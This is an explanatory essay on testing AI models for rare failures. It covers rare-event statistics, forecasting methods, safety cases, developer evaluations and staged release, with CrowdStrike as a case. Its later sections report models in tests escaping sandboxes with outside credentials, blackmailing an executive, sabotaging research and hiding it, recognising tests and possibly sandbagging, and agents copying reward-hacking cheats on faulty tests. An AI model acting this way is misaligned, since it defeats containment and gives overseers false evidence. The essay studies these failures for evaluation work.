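Ashmore wants these numbers because engineers make worse decisions without them. Suppose a program backs up a mechanical part that fails once in 100 uses, and the system also depends on a second part that fails once in 100,000. Engineers who can't measure the program's failure rate sometimes enter an absurdly low one in the fault tree, such as one in 10³¹, which makes the second part look like the one to improve. But if the evidence supports only a rate of one in 100 for the program, the program and the mechanical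 part will fail together once in 10,000 uses, which is ten times as often as the second part fails.

The method doesn't cover mistakes in the requirements or in how people use the software, and the tests have to match real inputs. It also works poorly for software that runs continuously, where engineers have to count hours instead of uses. To show less than one failure in a million hours at the same confidence, they would need about 4.6 million hours of testing, or more than 500 years. Faster computers have made large simulated tests practical, but Littlewood and Strigini note that the doubt then shifts to whether the simulator is accurate and whether the automatic checker catches every wrong answer.

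### A billion answers a day

Developers can test a language model quickly and in bulk, but people also use it far more than they use any aircraft system. If a model gives a billion answers a day and does something dangerous in one out of 10 million, it will do so about 100 times a day. A developer who tests 10,000 prompts drawn from the same kind of use before release has only a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure at least once. To have a 95% chance, the developer would need about 30 million prompts and a reliable way to judge every answer.

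Many testers also ask each question only once, although a model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put each of 313 plainly harmful requests to five small models 10,000 times. They also recorded the answer each model gave when it always chose the most likely next word.

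| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, likeliest words only (%) | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

All five models had been through safety training, and the requests used no tricks to get around it. Llama 3.1 and Qwen look equally safe when judged on a single answer, but differ when the answers are repeated. A refusal on the first try is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse every time.

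Sampling each question thousands of times takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduced the computation by a factor of 10 to 20 with importance sampling, altering the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common. But they found that harmless-looking changes in the wording of a request could raise or lower the risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording doesn't apply to another.

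### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A developer that can't test a million prompts may be able to predict the worst of them from a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, start by measuring how likely each test prompt is to produce the behaviour being tested for. A prompt that produced only refusals may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing that behaviour, and this estimate is more informative than a plain pass.

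Jones and colleagues then look at how the highest probability rises with the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has halved. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 will produce the behaviour one time in ten. In practice, they take the ten worst prompts in the test and fit a straight line to −ln(−ln p) against the logarithm of the number of prompts. The statistical theory of extreme values gives some reason to expect a straight line.

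They tried this on four Anthropic models with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast misuse across 90,000, the forecast was that close 86% of the time. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst. It also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being switched off, though a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does elsewhere.

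Most of the misuse forecasts were about the probability of one particular sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. But real users could get the same information in many other words. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and looked for a key term, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would work on more than half of attempts.

Jones and colleagues made forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, because they had to run the larger set to check them. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase. They expect the line to continue, and it may, but Butler and Finelli's objection to extrapolating from a program's first six faults applies here too, because nobody can check whether the line holds in the range where it matters most. Pernice and Aranguri (2026) add that the line may depend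 more on how the prompts vary than on how the model behaves. If so, a different collection of prompts could give a different line.

Pernice and Aranguri's method estimates the risk of a single prompt. They mix a model with a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests, measure how often various mixtures comply, and use the trend to estimate how often the original would. For one small model, this matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers. The method requires the less safe copy, and the trend is only an observed pattern that may not hold for other models.

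Jones and colleagues also assume that people will use the model as they did in the test, but users find new purposes for a model, and attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the extreme case of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests on ordinary prompts from today could run forever without triggering the failure. Hilton therefore thinks researchers should look inside the model to estimate such risks, which is close to Dijkstra's advice about the multiplier. So far, his team has tried its methods only on very small models.

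### Arguing from mixed evidence

Since counting alone can't show that these systems are safe, engineers combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. They begin with a claim about the system in a particular use, break it into smaller claims, and give evidence for each. In a safety case for an aircraft collision-avoidance device, for example, simulations could support a claim about average risk, and flight trials could support a claim that the simulated aircraft behave like real ones. A proof might cover certain pieces of the device's advice, and a failure search might show that the known weaknesses are rare. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can see which claim to challenge, such as the assumption that pilots respond within five seconds.

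Waymo also uses a safety case. It relies on the methods in the safety case to decide whether its cars are ready for the road, and uses its crash statistics as a check afterward.

A safety case can also reduce what engineers have to prove about any one part. British nuclear guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini described them in 1993, didn't let engineers assume that a plant's safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the software seemed. A plant that needed a lower risk had to add a separate safety system. Thirty thousand demands without a failure are enough to support a failure rate of one in 10,000 at 95% confidence, so engineers can run the test. They still have to show that the two systems won't fail for the same reason.

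The weak point of a safety case is how the evidence is combined. If a case rests on ten independent assumptions and each is 95% likely to be true, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten are. Few safety cases include such a calculation. Engineers checked the safety software for Britain's Sizewell reactor with Malpas, a tool that examines code without running it, in what was probably the largest analysis ever done with the tool. It found some problems, which the engineers judged harmless, and some parts of the program were too complex for it to analyse. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the value of this evidence in the safety case depended on the judgement of individual experts.

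Critics also object that safety cases encourage one-sided argument. The people who write them set out to show that the system is safe, they usually work for the company that built it, and people who look for support for a conclusion tend to find it. Leveson has made this objection, and would rather have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, and that the people preparing it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

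Defenders of safety cases can argue that a company will believe in its own product whether or not it writes down its reasons, and that outsiders can only challenge reasons they can read. This is a good argument when a regulator has the expertise, time and access to test the company's claims, and can refuse permission if they fail. Otherwise, a safety case mostly records why the company was already convinced that its product was safe.

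## How are AI models tested before release, and what do the tests miss?

Most testing of AI models happens inside the companies that build them, especially for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The developer runs evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves in set situations, and then decides whether the results are good enough for release.

### From training to release

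OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are computer environments that limit what the model can reach. In internal deployment, employees use the model for their own work. In external deployment, people outside the company get access. The model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

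Early on, OpenAI knows little about how a new model will behave, so it relies mostly on containment. It trains frontier models without live internet access, on virtual machines that separate them from the underlying computers. It also red-teams the containment, which means having people or other models try to make it fail. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents on the other side of a barrier. (An agent is a model that uses tools and takes actions on its own.)

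Containment is less effective during internal deployment because employees can connect the model to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages and its code. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI relies more at this stage on the model's training and on real-time monitoring for attempts to get around security limits or send confidential data outside the company.

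The safeguards a model needs depend on its abilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three areas to track: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model has High capability in an area if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it then needs adequate safeguards before release. It has Critical capability if it could open up new routes, and it then needs adequate safeguards during development too. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In August 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that OpenAI was looking to revise the framework, and that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

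Anthropic also makes the decision internally. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy gives several parties a veto over large advances in capability, including the chief executive, the board and a trust that helps choose the board. The company can rewrite the policy at any time.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, included capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do at its best. In one, the model looked for 1,829 software vulnerabilities that were already public and found 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In another, experts spent up to 16 hours on a difficult scientific task with the model's help. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results from the system card, the report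 that a developer publishes with a new model. Graders estimated that the experts' work would have taken 15 working days without the model. For work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5, the equivalent estimate was 8.4 days. But no team's plan has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's next threshold for biological risk.

Behaviour tests measure what a model chooses to do. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model could complete most of the tasks only by leaving the sandbox, so the correct response to those was to give up. It used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

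Anthropic also tests the safeguards around the model. It sells the same model in two versions, and the widely available one, Fable 5.2, has stricter filters that block risky requests about cybersecurity and biology. Early testing showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new filters are just as robust, but the fall in blocks doesn't show this, because a filter that missed more attacks would also block less.

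Finally, external evaluators test the model or review the developer's tests. For Mythos 5.2 these included the UK government's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit METR. METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. OpenAI has signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's behaviour tests.

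External evaluators bring fresh ideas about how a model could fail, but the developer sets the conditions of their work, and they often have only days to finish. KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR has disclosed an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies, because it depends on them for free computing and access to unreleased models. METR says it takes no other payment from them.

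### One behaviour test, step by step

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published a paper on how to design safety evaluations. One of its examples, as Business Standard describes it, involves a romance scam, in which a criminal pretends to love someone to take their money. The user says they want to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and never mentions a scam. The user's questions may look harmless individually, but together they reveal a plan to target vulnerable people.

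To turn this into a test, a team first writes a scenario that includes who the user is, what they really want and what a good response would be. Anthropic recommends that specialists in the subject, such as psychologists or biologists, help with this. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test for chatbots that act as companions, for example, has a card describing the user, a card describing the character that the chatbot plays, a scene, and a particular weakness to probe for each conversation.

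A second language model then plays the user. It is given the hidden goal and adapts its questions to the answers it gets. In the romance scam, its first questions might be about how widowed people meet new partners, and later ones might slowly move towards how to win the trust of a wealthy one. The tested model receives only its own role and the conversation so far, because it might behave differently if its input revealed what the test was about.

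A simulated user has to be believable. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) compared six models in the role of the user, in ten scenarios each. Five experts on the research team rated how realistic the users seemed, without knowing which model was which, and the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 5. They then used the same simulated user and settings in every test, so that differences in scores would more likely come from the models being tested. Experts can spot an artificial user, but their ratings can't show that the simulated users behave as the public does.

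A third model, the judge, reads the finished conversation and applies written rules. Under Anthropic's approach, one inappropriate answer at any point fails the whole conversation. *CompanionSafe* generates 1,300 conversations at each of four lengths, from one turn to seven, and calculates the failure rate for each length K:

failure rate = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y₁₃₀₀) / 1,300

Here y is 1 if the judge finds the conversation unsafe and 0 if not. If 65 conversations are unsafe, the rate is 5%. Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail. A model with an independent 2% chance of answering badly at each turn would fail in about 13% of seven-turn conversations.

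Judges make mistakes too. Anthropic warns that they can miss harmful information, rate longer answers more highly or favour models from their own developer. A judge may also pass a harmful answer because it contains a warning. False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails in one conversation in 1,000, and the judge wrongly flags one safe conversation in 100. Among 1,300 conversations, there will be about one real failure and 13 false alarms. Anthropic therefore recommends checking judges against human experts.

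Developers seldom say in advance what score would delay a release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not do well enough at staying within the limits of its task and authorisation, or at telling users what it had done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says this is hard to get right because a model that pushes through every obstacle will sometimes exceed its authority, while one that always stops does too little. OpenAI therefore has to score both problems, and a model with few violations can still fail. Jain called the company's bar "extremely high", but outsiders can't check that.

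Anthropic has drawn the same complaint. thezvi mostly agrees with the company's decisions on Mythos 5.2, but asks what result on the biology tests would have changed them. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* had already argued in 2025 that developers rarely explain why their results indicate safety.

Even a numerical threshold can leave room for argument. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that doubles the company's own rate of progress in AI research. The company said that Mythos 5.2 did not reach it. METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times for a slightly more advanced internal model, and thought it could be as high as 3. The day after the release, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

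### No complete specification

A simulator can automatically check a one-line rule for near mid-air collisions, but nobody has written such a rule for whether a chatbot is helpful and does no harm. The easiest substitute is to count refusals of dangerous requests, but a refusal can be the wrong response. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score on such a test while giving no help to someone in danger. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's view that "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". In cybersecurity, a model should refuse to carry out an attack but still explain how to defend against one.

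Some developers write a partial specification instead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sorts requests into four levels of harm, with 15 single prompts at each level for every type of harm. The judge can record that the model refused or that it "pivoted", meaning that it did not do what the user asked but helped with something else, such as finding support. Whether a response passes depends on its type and the request's level of harm. This works better than counting refusals, but someone still has to decide how harmful each request is, even though a nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question.

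Beam's developers ran 100 conversations for each type of harm, 60 with a single prompt and 40 with several turns. If a model passed all 100, the rule of three would support a failure rate below about 3%, but only for conversations like those in the test, and real users can write anything. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests chatbots on conversations about teenagers' mental health, varies three features of the simulated teenager within the same scenario: how openly they talk about the problem, how they react when the chatbot refuses, and how they respond to its suggestions. Even two options for each feature turn one scenario into eight.

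Missing requirements are harder to deal with than untested combinations. Nobody tested Ariane 5's inertial reference units on the rocket's actual trajectory because the specification didn't include it. Chatbot testers likewise can't test uses they haven't thought of.

### Scores that measure something else

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets developers compare models. Its construct validity is how well the score reflects what it is supposed to measure. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues describe their review of more than 400 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. About half of the papers didn't clearly define what their benchmark was meant to measure, and the vast majority fell short of good practice in at least one of five areas.

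Some of these benchmarks measure two things at once. If a benchmark requires answers in a particular data format, a model that is bad at the format will seem bad at the subject. In a test of dangerous abilities, this could make a model look safer than it is. The review covers published research, so it doesn't show how common such faults are in developers' private tests.

The gap between test scores and actual danger is larger for biological risk. A model can answer difficult questions about viruses without enabling anyone to make a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, existing tests arguably miss these physical obstacles, and only studies of people doing the practical work are likely to settle the question. Epoch AI still thought that Anthropic was largely justified in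 adding safeguards, because the tests showed that the danger was plausible. Such tests can justify caution even though they are a bad basis for declaring a model safe. Anthropic's trials with experts are closer to measuring the danger than a quiz is, but the participants produced plans and calculations rather than anything physical.

Scores can also rise without any improvement in the model's behaviour. If the test questions were in the model's training data, the model may recognise them. It may also earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test, which is called reward hacking. Anthropic recommends new and varied questions, but frequent changes make it harder to compare this year's model with last year's. Anthropic also found that results can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and on the order of the options.

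### Failures that take several turns

Single-prompt tests miss failures that develop during a conversation. According to Anthropic's November paper, people usually get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. *SAFE-Teen* lists other such failures, including giving a safe first answer and worse ones later, or not adapting when a teenager reveals something new.

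The length of a conversation itself seems to make models less reliable. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested whether the simulated attacker was instead getting better as it learned from the model's answers. It kept the harmful goal and the settings the same and measured the attacker's messages separately from the model's replies. The share of safe replies fell as the conversations got longer, but the attacker's messages did not become more harmful or more effective. A developer who collected the most dangerous messages and tested them one at a time would therefore still overestimate the model's safety.

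Developers now run multi-turn tests, but the conversations are short. Beam's averaged three turns and *CompanionSafe*'s go up to seven, while people can talk to a companion chatbot for months. Longer tests cost more and leave a larger share of possible conversations untried. If a user could respond in only three ways at each turn, there would be 2,187 possible conversations of seven turns and about 3.5 billion of 20 turns.

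### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an aircraft, a language model can often tell a test from real use. In October 2025, Tangermann reported in *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised many of Anthropic's behaviour tests and generally behaved "unusually well" afterwards. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic measured about 30 aspects of behaviour over 2,300 sessions. In about 29% of the transcripts, the model privately considered whether it was being tested, according to hugobowne's summary, *Overview*. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model.

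This makes the sandbox results harder to interpret. Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, the share of scenarios in which the model broke out fell from 39% to 3.1%. Training may have taught the model to respect boundaries, but the model may also have become better at noticing that a badly locked sandbox with an impossible task looks like a test. Anthropic doesn't treat the lower rate as proof of lower risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated the alignment risk of Fable 5, the risk that its behaviour doesn't match its developer's intentions, as very low. Fable 5 is from the same generation as Mythos 5. The company gave the 5.2 models a higher risk rating, low, although they escaped far less often.

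A test can lose its value once it is well known. In one version of a 2025 test involving a fictional company, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes* (2026) reports that several later Claude models never did so, but that Anthropic warned that prior knowledge of the test could have influenced this result. Researchers then wrote new scenarios. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with a research project without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and hid what it had done in 11. Twenty runs in a scenario designed to provoke failures are enough to show that the behaviour exists, but the researchers caution against using them to rank models.

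Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested also affects capability tests. Anthropic's 2026 risk report says a model could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, either because someone told it to or for reasons of its own. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes one possible motive, improving the model's chances of release. A low score on a dangerous task would then be weak evidence that the model can't do it.

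Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, argues that a clean result is weak evidence unless the tests reliably catch models with bad intentions. Suppose a developer initially sees a 10% chance that a model is secretly working against it. If the tests catch 90% of such models and never flag a good one, a pass lowers that chance to about 1%. If they catch only 20%, a pass lowers it to about 8%. Developers can estimate the catch rate by training models to misbehave and then testing them, but a model that learned to hide its aims by itself might be harder to catch.

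A model may recognise a test just because the story seems implausible, without deceiving anyone, and a model that often suspects a test in real use may behave well there too. Alex Mallen, also of Redwood Research, told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that current models aren't gaming their tasks to serve some long-term goal. In the same KPBS report, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam is more pessimistic, and says developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching.

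Developers are trying to make tests more realistic and to detect a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. The system card for Mythos Preview has sections on measuring this suspicion inside the model and on suppressing it. Suppressing it lets researchers see whether behaviour changes when the model is less aware of the test, so Anthropic can check its results without having to fool the model.

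Realistic tests can themselves cause harm. In 2026, models under test reached computer systems belonging to outside organisations. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, a former OpenAI researcher compares this danger to the risk of a new aircraft falling on bystanders during a test flight. Anthropic has since stopped many of its tests that involve internet access, at least for now. This protects outsiders, but the lack of a working internet connection gives a model one more clue that it is in a test.

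### Agents that copy one another

Most evaluations test one model at a time, although companies increasingly use agents in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments to test whether agents learn to cheat from each other. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

Each agent got a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were instructed not to write code that singled out particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the faulty test or report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer to pass the test.

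When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if not. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone got this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When agents in teams had an empty file and instructions without the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

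Seeing another agent's cheat also affected whether agents cheated. The table shows the percentage that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the file.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result doesn't extend to all Claude models, since Vaid mentions another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

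Catching the cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one cheat out of 172. But the next agent could still see the code in the file, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Agents seem to treat the label "accepted" as permission, but they can also learn a working method from the code itself, which would explain why a rejected cheat still spreads.

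Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see six neighbours' unlabelled code, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Cheating among the others rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent started cheating to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12%. Warnings were much less effective after the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment with small teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was labelled accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

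It is less clear whether the habit lasts. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Every task in these experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. About four fifths of the agents were copies of a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. But tbreak describes a similar case in a DeepMind experiment where 100 agents worked on mathematical problems. After the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems, one found a flaw in the automatic grader and shared it, and the agents cleared the remaining 34 in 27 minutes with fake proofs. About 24% of the agents objected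 but had no way to stop the others.

Vaid concludes that testing agents in isolation misses this kind of failure, and that evaluations should let agents see the graded work of others. Developers wouldn't need to run a whole swarm. In many of the experiments, Vaid gave an agent a file containing a cheat that another agent had written earlier. The sentence about acceptance changed the behaviour of agents even when they worked alone, so testers could have found its effect by varying the instructions, if they had thought to do so.

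### What makes models easier to test

In some ways, AI models are much easier to test than aircraft. The scripted flight tests of ACAS X covered 279 encounters, while Angell and colleagues collected more than 15 million answers from small models to measure how often they were harmful. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and the tested copies can be identical to the one users get. Aircraft engineers have to simulate the aircraft as well as its surroundings, but AI developers can run the real model and simulate only the surroundings.

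Researchers can also repeat a situation with only one detail changed. Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels, and none of them remembered seeing it before. Researchers can't do this with pilots, who learn from each trial. Changing one detail at a time makes the causes of a failure easier to find, and a developer who fixes one can rerun every earlier test overnight to check that nothing else has broken.

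Models can also help test each other by playing the users, judging the answers and attacking the containment. But similar models may share blind spots, as Ariane 5's two identical navigation units did. A judge that doesn't recognise a type of harm will miss it however many conversations it reviews. Developers can exchange tests too, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. This exposed the models to scenarios that their own developers had not written.

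Looking inside a model may be the greatest advantage, because it could reveal problems that don't show in the model's behaviour. OpenAI has brought in the company Goodfire to analyse models during training. Vaid tried a simple version on the small Llama 3.1 8B model, looking for the pattern of internal activity that appears when someone tells the model that cheating is allowed. On a scale where 0 is an agent working alone and 1 is an agent with explicit permission, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. This fits the idea that the label works as permission, but the margins of error overlap, and frontier models are far larger and harder to interpret.

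## When is it reasonable to release first and fix later?

The strongest objection to long testing before release is that many failures appear only in real use, in situations no tester would have imagined. Developers can often repair software within hours, and waiting can also cause harm. A security update that spends a month in testing leaves customers exposed to attack for that month. Waymo's cars seem to have had about 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. Much of that benefit would have been lost if the company had waited for proof of safety before carrying passengers.

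Among AI companies, OpenAI has made this argument most fully. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". OpenAI had just spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training, and still thought it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse the model. It therefore favoured releasing new systems to a gradually growing group of people and improving them based on what it observed. It also argued that society needs time to adjust to AI, and that people can discuss a technology better once they have used it.

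OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and explains its reasoning in *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025. The company used to expect a sudden jump from toy systems to AI that could change the world. If so, developers could learn little about the dangerous system from earlier ones, and could only practise for it by treating those earlier ones with unusual caution, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld GPT-2. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, so that developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The argument depends on each model failing in similar ways to the one before, and OpenAI warns that lessons from earlier models may not hold for later ones.

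Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the post. According to Fortune (2025), he thought it inclined the company to release models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Safety tests rarely produce evidence that strong, so such a rule would nearly always favour release. OpenAI does say in the post that if a model's risks outweighed its benefits, it might limit access to trusted users, or release only tools the model had developed. But the post doesn't specify how much evidence this would take, and refers hard decisions to the company's Preparedness Framework.

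Mykel Kochenderfer, a Stanford engineer whose early work led to ACAS X, also wants developers to learn from real use, but only after a lot of testing. In the May 2025 Stanford University interview *Advancing responsible AI in high-stakes environments*, he recommends rigorous simulation followed by a limited deployment, as Waymo did in San Francisco. Engineers use what they learn to improve the simulations, and expand to other areas over time. He says AI developers have paid relatively little attention to evaluating systems before deployment, and worries that people will come to depend on these systems before anyone properly understands them.

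### Four conditions

Releasing first is reasonable when each failure does little or reversible harm, few people are exposed at first, and the developer notices problems quickly and can undo the release. A photo app with a button in the wrong place easily meets all four conditions. An insulin pump that occasionally gives ten times the right dose fails the first condition, and meeting the other three would only limit the number of deaths.

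Staged release is the usual way to limit how many people are exposed to a fault. The developer gives a new version to a small share of users and widens access if nothing goes wrong. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls the first group a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect dangerous gas. It recommends staged release because a test environment never exactly matches the real one, and because releasing a version to everyone at once also exposes everyone to its faults.

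### One session in 100,000

Suppose a service handles 100 million sessions a day, and an update contains a fault that appears in one session in 100,000. The fault will appear about 1,000 times on the first day if every session gets the update at once, but only about ten times if 1% of sessions do.

The chance that the fault won't appear in those million sessions is about one in 22,000. A test of 10,000 realistic sessions before release would have had only about a 10% chance of including it. The first stage of a release can therefore be a much larger test, with real users, than the one the developer ran beforehand.

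But someone still has to notice the ten failures. If the program crashes and reports why, ten reports with the same cause will stand out. If the fault is bad advice, the only sign may be complaints. Suppose users already complain after one session in 1,000. A million sessions will produce about 1,000 complaints, and chance alone will typically move that number up or down by about 30, which is enough to hide ten more. If every session used the update, there would be about 100,000 complaints, typically varying by about 300. An extra 1,000 would be noticeable, but the fault would already have affected 1,000 sessions.

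In Google's own example, a much more obvious fault makes 20% of requests fail. If the canary running the faulty version gets 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. Engineers can barely see this in the overall error rate, so they compare the canary with the rest of the service over the same period. The canary also has to run long enough, and at busy enough times, to represent normal use. If the alarms are too sensitive, operators may start to ignore them.

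Staging helps less if the harm takes time to show. Suppose nobody can recognise the one-in-100,000 fault until 30 days after the update. If the developer keeps the update at 1% for those 30 days, there will be about 300 failures, compared with about 29,000 if it sees no problem on the first day and releases the update to everyone.

Very rare faults are also likely to go undetected in a small initial release. A fault that occurs in one session in 10 million has only about a 10% chance of appearing on the first day of a 1% release, but will appear about ten times a day after full release.

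Waze, which makes a navigation app, estimates that staged (canary) releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that affect users. Google Cloud reported the estimate while promoting a tool for such releases.

### An update that reached every machine

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, citing Microsoft for the figure, reports that this was under 1% of all Windows machines, but that the crashes caused major disruption at hospitals and airlines.

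CrowdStrike's Falcon software looks for attacks partly from inside the Windows kernel, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated Falcon. It tested new program code extensively, then released it to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small data files that specified new kinds of attack for the program to look for. Attackers change their methods quickly, so these files had to go out fast. An automatic validator checked each file, but CrowdStrike did not release the files in stages.

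The fault had been in the program since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces it to a new feature whose definition listed 21 inputs, although the code supplied only 20. Engineers tested the feature by hand and with 12 automated test cases, but the 21st field in the automated cases always contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing input. The feature also passed a stress test in March, and the first four files that used it worked. CrowdStrike tested each version of the program with methods that included fuzzing and fault injection. Microsoft then ran its certification tests, but with the data files that existed at the time.

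One of the July files required a specific value in the 21st field. The validator approved it because it was also written for 21 inputs. Falcon then looked for the 21st item in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike says it released the file because of the March stress test, its trust in the validator and the success of the earlier files.

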